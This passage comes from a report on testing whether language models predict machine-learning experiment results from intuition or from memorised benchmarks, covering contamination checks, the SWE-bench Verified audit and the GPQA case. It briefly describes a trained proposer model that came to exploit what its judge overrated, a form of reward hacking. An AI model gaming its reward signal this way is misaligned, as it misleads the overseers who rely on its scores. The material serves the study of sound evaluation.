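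They then plotted each model's predictions against the actual changes and drew the best-fitting straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, from 0 if it accounts for none to 1 if every point lies on the line. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is 1σ larger.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Estimated share of the best idea's gain |
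|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

The last column answers a practical question. If a researcher can run only one of many ideas and picks the one the model ranks highest, how much of the best idea's gain will that achieve? Bansal and colleagues assume that predicted and actual changes both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and that their correlation is *r*, which is the square root of R². Suppose that the highest of several predictions is on average *m* standard deviations above the mean prediction. The actual change for that idea is then on average *r* × *m* standard deviations above the mean actual change. The idea that is really the best is on average *m* above it, since the actual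 changes follow the same curve. The share is therefore

(*r* × *m*) ÷ *m* = *r* = √R²

For Opus 5.5, √0.49 = 0.70. With ten ideas, *m* is about 1.54, so picking by the model's forecast gains 0.70 × 1.54 ≈ 1.08 standard deviations over the average idea.

This is an approximation, because most of the real changes were near zero and so don't follow a bell curve very closely. The 70% figure also comes from pooling all the tasks, whereas a researcher usually chooses among ideas for one task. Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.39 on dog breeds to 0.94 on spotting toxic comments, which would give shares of 62% and 97%. GPT-6 Astra's R² on classifying leaves was 0.02, which would give 14%.

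Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates how much ideas change the score. This is true of the ideas that turned out to have large effects, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are too close to the average, because an unsure forecaster should predict closer to the average. If the forecasts are right on average at every size, the slope equals R², and each of the five slopes in the table is higher than that model's R². Dividing R² by the slope gives how much the actual change rises when the prediction rises by 1σ. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.8σ, so its forecasts are slightly too extreme.

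The figures for direction also need a baseline. When the researchers asked for improvements, the score rose for 88% of the ideas from Fable 5.1, 62% of those from GPT-6 Astra and 52% of those from Kimi K3. When they asked for worse scores, 15%, 15% and 27% of the ideas improved it anyway. A reader who could tell only which instruction the writer had received, and always predicted that direction, would be right about 74% of the time, which is better than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did. The ban on hints should have limited clues to the instruction, but Bansal and colleagues don't report a check for them. One could ask a model to guess the instruction from the description alone, though it might guess correctly because it judged the idea well.

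The researchers did check two other possible problems. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about others' ideas. Results also depended little on which model implemented an idea. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them. But each idea in the main dataset ran only once, so part of each measured change may be chance, and nobody knows how high an R² a perfect forecaster could reach. The tasks were also small, with runs of at most 15 minutes, so the results may not carry over to the training of large language models.

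### New results from old contests

No model could have been trained on the outcomes in this experiment, because nobody had tried these particular edits to these programs before. But the contests are old and their leaderboards are public, so a model may have been trained on winning solutions and discussions of what worked on the same data.

One of the tasks is to predict which people who asked strangers online for a free pizza received one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known. This improved the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, and Kimi K3 a decline of 0.54σ. The column helps because a request usually has a known giver only if somebody gave a pizza. Opus 5.5's forecast doesn't show whether it worked this out from the column's name or had read about the column in a discussion of the contest.

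Keeping the test private would not have helped because the relevant material was already public, which is the reason Angulo and colleagues give. The experiment's rules forbade the models that implemented ideas from looking up solutions to the contest, but this did not affect what the predicting models remembered from training. The paper reports no test of that memory.

Remembering that a certain column won this contest is closer to having seen the answer than knowing from general experience that a certain method usually works well on tables of data. Bansal and colleagues wanted to measure the intuition a model brings to a new task, but these tasks were probably not new to the models. The R² of 0.49 is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 can predict the effects of new edits to programs for well-known problems, but weaker evidence that it can do so for problems nobody has written about. Zheng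 and colleagues' results have the same weakness, because the programs they used also came from MLE-bench contests.

### Whether the model may reason first

If a model reasons before answering, its score includes what it can work out beyond its quick judgement. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.3% of the time with reasoning and 55.9% without, on a smaller set of pairs.

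Bansal and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned, from the lowest setting to the highest. R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These estimates are uncertain because the test had only 269 ideas. Only GPT-6 Astra's gain was clearly above zero, though Opus 5.5's nearly was. All the scores in the table above come from the highest setting, so a lower setting would have made the best models look much less capable.

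Reasoning gives the model more opportunity to recognise a contest and recall what it has read about that contest, even though it adds no information to the prompt. Banning reasoning would not stop the model from giving memorised answers, and written reasoning at least gives the tester something to inspect.

Some testers tell the model not to use its memory. Zhao and colleagues' prompt, for example, forbids the model to identify the experiment or rely on remembered results. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on questions about world events. Models told to forget an outcome made different forecasts from models that had never learned it. A model told to answer as of January 2023 still used its knowledge that Joe Biden would later withdraw from the presidential race. Structured reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so testers still need cases the model hasn't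 seen.

### How much background to supply

A model can't judge an experiment it doesn't understand, so it needs some background. Bansal and colleagues compared three amounts of background: the idea alone, the idea with the edits to the code, and both of these with a description of the data and its first 20 rows. Removing the edits lowered R² for the three strongest models. Adding the description helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

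Zheng and colleagues controlled for prompt length. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 56.7% of the time with only the task and the code, 61.3% with a written report about the data added, and 56.8% with a report about unrelated data instead. The gain therefore came from the report's content, not its length. But GPT-5.1 wrote the reports, and they included advice as well as facts. One included the fact that only 8.5% of the cases were positive and a recommendation to use a different measure of success. Part of the 61.3% may therefore reflect GPT-5.1's judgement rather than DeepSeek's.

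The background given to a model can also contain most of the answer. Zhao and colleagues gave models the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to forecast the rest. On their skill score, repeating the last value shown gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on smooth curves, but a program that only extends the curve, using no other information about the experiment, scored 0.62. So most of the model's score on these curves required no intuition about machine learning.

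To test that intuition separately, Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of small models that differed by one code change, which took effect only after the part of the curve they showed. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and got all 36 pairs right. However, every pair tested the same change under different settings and random starts, so a model only had to know that the change was harmful to get them all right. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the size of the harm well, at 0.098 against a measured 0.116.

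Questions in the same prompt can give away one another's answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasting in simulated worlds, includes true-or-false statements about how those worlds work. The testers put the true and false versions of each statement in separate prompts, but still found ten items that gave clues to other statements in the same prompt or got clues from them. They recalculated the results without these items, but acknowledge that this can't fully undo the leak, because the clues were already in the prompt when the models answered the rest. Asking each question in its own prompt is safer.

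Finally, when Zhao and colleagues let models search for papers and code, their software removed every result from the run's own project so that the models couldn't look up the answer. They did not rely on telling the models to ignore such results.

### Results of similar experiments

The last decision is whether to show solved cases to the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using 2,653 experiments in nine "research environments". Each environment has a fixed starting point, such as a small language model with a standard way of training it, and each experiment changes something about that starting point and measures the gain or loss. Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of experiments it had not been shown, first without any records of past experiments and then with records from the same environment in its prompt.

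The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains, including results for two simple statistical methods that used the same records. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar past experiments and predicts their median gain. Ridge regression predicts the gain from a weighted sum of the experiment's features.

| Environment | Records | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Opus 5 with records |
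|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training OLMo3-100M | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Teaching a model to code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised the correlation for Opus 5 from 0.506 to 0.774. The first figure measures the model's intuition, meaning what it could predict from its training. The second measures how well it learns from examples the tester supplies. A laboratory with its own records would find the second figure useful, but it describes the model together with a particular set of records, and different records would give a different score.

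The simple methods show how much the records contribute by themselves. Ridge regression's only information about machine learning came from the records, and its average correlation was about 0.60, higher than Opus 5's without them. With the records, Opus 5 did better than ridge regression, so it was doing more than looking up similar cases.

The records become a serious leak when they include close copies of the question, because almost any method can do well if the prompt contains a near-copy with its answer. Researchers often run a "sweep", a series of experiments that differ only in a few settings, and the results within a sweep can be almost the same. On one group of training runs, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average error was 0.031 without any records, 0.027 with records from other sweeps, and 0.0021 with records from the same sweep. The error of a simple statistical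 method fell from 0.154 to 0.0037 when it could use the same sweep.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues used records only from the other four environments and removed near-duplicates. They don't report removing near-duplicates in the first test, so close copies may account for part of the rise to 0.774. In the second test, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and the improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero in three of the five environments. The nearest-neighbour method reached only 0.36 and ridge regression 0.25, so these records were of little use to methods that couldn't adapt them to a new setting.

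In one case, the records were misleading. The question was about a variant of Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted a gain of 0.018. But this environment already used Muon, and the change made things worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus 5 had predicted that it would make things worse by 0.035.

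A score measured with records also holds only for cases similar to those in the records. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 records and used it to judge proposals while they trained another model to write better ones. As the proposals changed, the judge's accuracy at picking the better of two fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. The training had rewarded whatever kinds of proposals the judge overrated. Adding results for recent proposals to the records made the judge much more accurate. On one set of late proposals, its accuracy was 61% with the updated records and 46% with the original ones.

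### Reporting scores with and without examples

A tester who supplies solved examples should also put the same questions to the same model without them, keeping the amount of reasoning and the rest of the prompt unchanged. The score without examples measures intuition, and the difference between the two scores is the gain from examples. OLMo3-100M scores 0.62 without examples and 0.90 with them, a gain of 0.28. The report should also give the score of a simple method that uses the same examples, here 0.78 for nearest neighbours, and state how many examples there were, where they came from and how the tester removed close copies.

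A model judging "without records" can still have other information, and the report has to describe that too. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, the models saw a complete program and its current score. Reports often omit such details. Angulo and colleagues had two people check 41 documents about AI evaluations, and only 13% reported how much effort had gone into getting answers out of the model. The two often disagreed about what to count, so the figure is approximate.

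Reporting only the score with records can also hide differences between models. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models on OLMo3-100M. Without records, their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62, so the worst model tended to put the experiments in the wrong order. With records, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.90. Someone who saw only the second set of scores would think all 13 models had good intuition about the experiments.

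## Checking whether the model has seen the examples or close copies

A careful prompt can't help if the model learned the answer in training, so testers also check whether it has seen the questions. If they have the training data, they can search it for the test questions. If they have only the model, they can examine the probabilities it gives to the questions, or just its replies if the service doesn't reveal probabilities.

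All of these checks can flag a question the model never saw (a false alarm) or clear one it did see (a miss). After a miss, the tester counts memory as intuition.

### Searching the training data

Most developers search the training data for runs of words that also appear in a test question, such as any 13 consecutive words. When they find a match, they remove the training document or drop the question from the test. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published procedures for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers described compares strings of text in a similar way. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for similar meaning, and it gives no details.

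Word matching causes false alarms when a question quotes a well-known passage, because the passage can be in the training data without the question. Matching shorter sequences produces more of these false alarms, while matching longer ones misses more copies. The method also easily misses reworded copies. Changing every thirteenth word leaves no 13-word sequence intact, and translating the question leaves almost nothing to match.

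An embedding search compares meanings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If we treat each list as an arrow in space, |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The search returns the training texts nearest to each test question, but these may share only its topic. Two questions about the same drug can be very similar and have different answers, so a person or another model still has to read the pairs.

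Testers who can't see the training data sometimes search the web for the test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the top five search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This method can wrongly flag a question, since a page on the web may not have been in any model's training data, and it can miss one, since search engines return only short extracts. They also estimated that exposure added about 4 points to scores, but they didn't measure this effect directly. They multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4.

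### Reworded copies in the data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues could search the model's training data directly, because the developers of Olmo 3 publish it. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the text from the main stage of training and for all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They then looked for semantic duplicates of two programming tests. One is a set of contest problems from Codeforces, and the other, MBPP, is a set of short Python exercises for beginners.

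For each test problem, the researchers picked 100 items from the most similar 0.1% of each of five training datasets. They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test problem, then had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck every flagged pair. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the Codeforces problems and for every MBPP problem.

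They then ran the developers' filters on the duplicates they had found. The table gives the share of duplicate pairs each filter removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 matching characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 (13-word sequences) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

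These figures slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned its data and removed the copies that were easiest to find before the search began. The table describes only the data that remained, but that is the data Olmo 3 trained on.

How alarming the 76% is depends on what counts as a duplicate. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its "duplicate" in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 becomes +1 and each 1 becomes −1, the two problems are the same, and a well-known algorithm solves both. When the researchers sorted a sample of their duplicates, 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs were different problems with an identical algorithm. Only 25% and 22%, respectively, were near-verbatim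 copies or paraphrases in the same language.

A programmer who recognises that a new problem can be solved with a familiar algorithm is using intuition in Simon's sense. So these duplicates undermine a claim that the model can devise the algorithm by itself, but not a claim that it can recognise when to apply it.

The percentages also depend on the judging models. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. They regard their figures as lower bounds because of these misses and because they searched only 1% of the main training text. A judge can also inflate the figures. If it wrongly flags just 1% of pairs, a problem checked against 100 candidates has a 63% chance of at least one false duplicate. The first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of some kinds of pair,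 so the 76% relies heavily on the second judge being strict. The MBPP figure is easier to believe, because the exercises are so basic (one asks for a function that removes the odd numbers from a list) that any large collection of code will contain most of them.

The search also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training. The developers had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. They have since corrected the data.

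### Unusually likely text

Few developers publish their training data, so testers usually can't search it for the test questions. A tester with access to a model's probabilities can instead check whether the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in small models whose training data included a single copy of the test.

It is hard to decide what counts as suspicious, because some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, such as a standard instruction or a count in Roman numerals. Schaeffer and colleagues could train clean models for comparison, but an outside tester must use a different model or newer questions in the same style, and either comparison may show differences that exposure didn't cause. Spiesberger and colleagues add that tests of this kind mostly depend on exact wording, so they are unlikely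 to detect semantic duplicates.

Contamination Detection via Context, a method by Ribalta and co-workers at Nvidia, doesn't need a second model. It measures the model's confidence on a question presented first alone and then after other items from the same test. If the model hasn't seen the test, the extra items usually raise its confidence, because they show the test's style and subject. If it has memorised the test, they may lower its confidence by disrupting the memorised sequence. In the researchers' experiments, the scores clearly separated datasets a model had trained on from those it hadn't. However, a model trained on many similar tests might also gain little from the extra items, so a high contamination score doesn't necessarily mean that it saw this one.

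Oren and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, made use of the order of the questions. A published test is a file with the questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never read the file has no reason to prefer it to any other. The tester therefore computes the probability of the whole file in its published order, shuffles the questions many times, and computes the probability of each shuffled version. The chance that an unexposed model would favour the published order this strongly is

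*p* = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If the published order scores higher than all of 99 shuffles, *p* is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. No other check here limits false alarms so precisely. The limit holds only if the order is arbitrary, so it fails if the questions run from easy to hard or if one refers to the one before. The test also detects nothing if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the training data contained them one at a time on different web pages, or reworded. A positive result applies to the file as a whole, so it doesn't show which questions to drop.

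### Completing a truncated question

A tester who can see only a model's replies can show it the beginning of a question and check whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in *Reasoning or Memorization?* because several research groups had improved the models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by rewarding answers at random. The improvement was strange, since random rewards contain no information about mathematics and did not help Meta's Llama model.

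One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly (whether 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power), then wrote a solution and the correct answer, 7. Llama invented a different question. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question word for word, depending on how much of it they were given.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 80% shown | 60% | 40% | Llama 3.1 8B: 80% shown | 60% | 40% |
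|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME is an annual American mathematics contest. The 2025 contest and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5's release, so they show how often the check gives a false positive. When shown 80% of each question, both models completed 5% of LiveMathBench and at least 10% of AIME 2025, presumably because contest problems often end in stock phrases. When shown 60%, neither model completed any question from the new tests, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500 at 60% is very strong evidence that its training data included the problems.

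Given 60% of each question, the model also produced the correct final answer to 53.6% of them, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The partial questions didn't contain enough information to work out these answers, but the model may have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it. This test doesn't measure how much having seen the questions helped. Wu and colleagues tested whether exposure explained the strange result by generating new arithmetic problems and repeating the training on them. On these problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse.

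A low completion rate is much less informative than a high one. A completion fails if a single word differs, and a model that learned a reworded copy is unlikely to reproduce the original wording. Bordt and colleagues' experiments suggest that later training can also erase the exact words.

### Guessing a masked option

Multiple-choice questions allow another test of recall. The tester hides one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is correct, and asks for the hidden one. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but not the exact wording of a wrong one. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on six models with their 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time. When one long word of each question was hidden instead, the models restored it 47% of the time. The researchers flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised,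 meaning that the model got the hidden word or at least half the words of the hidden option.

This figure is far too high to accept as it stands. A random guess at a missing word is very unlikely to be right, but a reader can often infer the word from the rest of the sentence. Wrong options can be predictable too. For example, after "I only", "II only" and "both", the fourth is very likely "neither". Wu and colleagues could tell recall from good guessing by comparing results with those on newly written questions, but the researchers here had no such questions.

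DeepSeek-R1's results give a further reason for doubt. The model never reproduced an option or a word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%, which the researchers see as a special form of memory. But in another of their experiments, this strong model answered only 29% of MMLU questions correctly, hardly better than guessing among four options. A fault in the software that read its replies would explain all of these results.

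Other checks that need only the model's replies include the Zero-CoT Probe, in which the model answers without any working, and recall audits, which test what a model can reproduce about a research paper.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The checks are more convincing when combined, as in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check whether it works. The original fix, called the gold patch, has been public for years.

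In February 2026, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had access to the task, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns per task to get the other model to reveal details, and it changed its approach as it went. One judging model rated how much the replies revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away in its own questions. People then reviewed the strongest cases.

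All three models could reproduce material from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the key details of a task's description and the exact code change, with line numbers, from only the task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 received part of a task description that mentioned a missing username, and it added a condition about a missing password that was in the gold patch but not in the text it received. OpenAI published these as examples and gave no overall rate, so they show that the models had seen some of the material but not how much of any score depends on it.

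A separate review of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently comes closer to measuring the effect. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Often the hidden tests required something the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. These faulty tasks resemble those in LeakScale, which contain no clue to the answer, so a model without prior exposure can pass only by a lucky guess.

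GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that this setting was added around version 4.1 of the software. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test. About 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

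OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same interrogation found fewer and milder cases and no complete gold patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation, after a review estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken, a flaw that a check for exposure can miss.

### Why the unseen half of an exposed test is not clean

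When a check finds that a model has seen half of a test, scoring it on the other half may not solve the problem, and Spiesberger and colleagues' training experiments show why. They worked mainly with murder mysteries from MuSR, in which a model reads a long story and decides which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes from a tree of facts. To make semantic duplicates, the researchers wrote a new story, either from the same tree or after replacing branches that didn't affect the solution.

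This training raised Olmo 3's score by about 20 points on both halves. Even the most heavily altered duplicates raised it from 66.0% to about 88%. The memorisation score of a single story would still be close to zero, because a model trained without that story would do just as well on it.

Part of the gain came from instruction rather than exposure to the mysteries. The training material included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which solves about 92% of the mysteries. Olmo 3 reached only about 82% when the solutions came from GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model.

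The researchers also tried to match the amount of duplication in real data. For MBPP, about 40% of the nearest 0.1% of training texts had been true duplicates, which is about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. They therefore took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each mystery. They trained one model on this mix, a second on only ordinary examples for comparison, and a third on the mix with exact copies in place of the duplicates. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers, after ten passes through the data, on 125 other mysteries that none of the models had seen in any form.

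| Model | Ordinary examples only | With semantic duplicates | Gain (points) | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | +11.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | +9.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | +11.4 | 75.0 |

The results for the two Qwen models are solid, but the result for Olmo 3 is less so. Halfway through training, its gain was zero, and some of the later gap arose because the comparison model got worse. The term "natural rate" also needs qualifying, because the rate comes from easy programming exercises and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Duplicating all 125 mysteries at once made murder mysteries 5% of the training set. The total share may well be smaller in real data, where one exercise can duplicate several test items.

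Randomly splitting an exposed test clearly does not give a clean half, because both halves share the template that the model learned. Bordt and colleagues' unseen questions did stay clean, probably because the team had mixed seven benchmarks and removed the near-copies.

The other tests in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments fall between these cases. Exact copies of MBPP exercises added 16.6 points on the exercises the model had seen and only 2.4 on the others, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the first group and 7.2 on the second. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped on both the seen and "unseen" halves, but rewordings did not help, and one heavily altered version lowered the model's score by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 had already seen about half of these puzzles, so the "unseen" half included some it had seen.

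To check whether any text on the same subject would have helped, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the texts from its own data that were most similar to the test items without being duplicates. The MuSR score hardly changed (68.6% with one set of texts and 65.3% with another), the MBPP score rose by an insignificant 2.4 points, and the ZebraLogic score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. They conclude that duplication causes the gains, not similarity of topic. The comparison is weak for MuSR, because the most similar texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR mystery. The experiment rules out a benefit from loosely related text, but it doesn't show how training on a different kind of detective puzzle, with its own structure, would have affected the score.

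The claim that the gains are shallow rests on control tests, which are the weakest part of the work. The control for MuSR was the set of detective puzzles, on which Olmo 3 already scored close to chance (28%, against about 24%). The control for ZebraLogic was a science quiz, which has little to do with logic puzzles. Only MBPP had a closely related control, the programming test HumanEval, and the gains did carry over to it, with semantic duplicates raising the score from 55.3% to 67.0%. The researchers advise choosing a control that is from the same field and on which the model scores well above chance.

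### The GPQA case

A case from July 2026 shows how reworded test questions can get into a model's training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened to Soofi S, an open model with about 32 billion parameters released by a publicly funded German consortium. For the late part of training, the team prepared paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, intending to use only the questions that each benchmark's makers had set aside for training. GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, has no such set. Its makers published all of its questions in one file labeled "train" by default, and the team's software chose files by their label. The model therefore trained on paraphrases of the test in both German and English, including GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report.

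The team had been watching the model's scores throughout. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the paraphrases were added. Over the same period, its score rose by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions and by 18.3 on HumanEval, so the 11.1-point gain on GPQA Diamond looked normal. Outsiders discovered the problem by reading the published data. Nobody knows how much of the gain came from the paraphrases, because no version of the model was trained without them.

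All the practice questions together made up about 0.05% of the data for that stage. A small amount can matter more late in training, when little new text follows to weaken its effect.

Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared. They also found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which they had reported. In future they will approve each file individually and search the training data for word sequences from their tests. Approving each file would have prevented the accident, but the search probably wouldn't have, since the questions were paraphrases.

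The corrected collection still contains paraphrased practice questions from the other 21 benchmarks. Training on these questions is legitimate because the benchmarks' makers released them for that purpose. But they come from the same source as the test questions, and MuSR showed how much such practice can raise a score. Soofi S scores higher than Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture, on the older coding tests HumanEval (73.8% to 72.2%) and MBPP (70.2% to 67.5%). It scores lower on LBPP (31.0% to 38.1%), a coding test whose makers took contamination into account. Practice on the older style of problem could produce this pattern, although other differences in the training data could too.

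### What to hold out

A tester who builds a held-out set has to decide whether to keep the model from seeing each item, the item and all its copies, or the whole type of task. The choice should match the tester's claim, so that whatever the tester describes as new is new to the model.

| Held out | What the model may still have seen | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Rewordings of it, and other items like it | The model did not simply repeat a stored text |
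| The item and its group of copies | Other items of the same type | The model can judge new cases of this type |
| The type of task | Other types of task | The model's judgement carries over to new types |

Holding out single items is rarely enough. To split a collection properly, the tester links all the items that give away one another's answers and puts each linked group entirely on one side. For a research result, the group includes every text that reveals the result and any near-identical experiments, such as runs from the same sweep. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 18,438 questions about pairs of programs came from only 895 programs, so each program appears in about 41 questions. A random split of the questions would put nearly every program on both sides, and a model could learn which programs are good from one side and use this to answer questions on the other.

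Holding out the group is right for the claim that a model can predict new results in a familiar field. A claim about unfamiliar fields requires holding out the whole field or contest. Wang and colleagues did this for the records they supplied by taking them only from other research environments, but they did not do it for what the model had learned in training. Holding out more than the claim requires would also remove legitimate experience.

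Outsiders can't choose what a model trains on, but they can use the same rule to decide what to discard. If they find one reworded copy of a test item, they should drop that item and everything linked to it. If they find that the model has practised on the test's template, dropping items won't help, and they can claim only that the model does well on tests of that type.

### When a check finds nothing

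A negative result is worth as much as the check's ability to find what is there. Suppose a tester thinks it as likely as not that the training data contain one reworded copy of a question. A word-matching filter that catches 6.5% of such copies finds nothing. The probability of a copy falls from 50% only to

(0.5 × 0.935) ÷ (0.5 × 0.935 + 0.5) ≈ 48%

A check that caught 95% of copies would have brought it down to about 5%.

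Searching a sample has a similar weakness. If a corpus contains 100 copies of a question scattered at random, a 1% sample has a 37% chance of including none of them. With 300 copies, the chance falls to about 5%. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in their 1% sample of Olmo 3's main training text, which rules out heavy duplication there but not a few dozen copies.

A tester should try the check on known cases before relying on it. These should include questions that the model certainly trained on, some of them reworded, and questions written after its training ended. If the check then finds no sign that the model has seen the test, the tester should report that result along with the share of trained-on questions the check caught and the share of new questions it wrongly flagged. Known reworded cases are hard to find for a closed model, and without them a tester can report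 only that the model does not reproduce the wording of the test. If a question is about a published trial, the model may still have read the result in one of the many other places that describe it.

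## Changing known examples so that memory no longer helps

A right answer given without working looks the same whether it comes from intuition or memory, and searching for traces can't settle which it was. A tester who suspects that a model has read a question can instead change the question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If the model also gets the changed question right, it probably didn't need to remember the original.

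### The Zero-CoT Probe

Letting the model reason first makes its memory harder to detect, because a capable model can then solve both the original question and the changed one. Lan and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers report training on the practice questions of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. With full reasoning, the model solved 95.8% of a sample of these questions and 96.2% of the changed versions, so its scores did not show that it had seen the originals.

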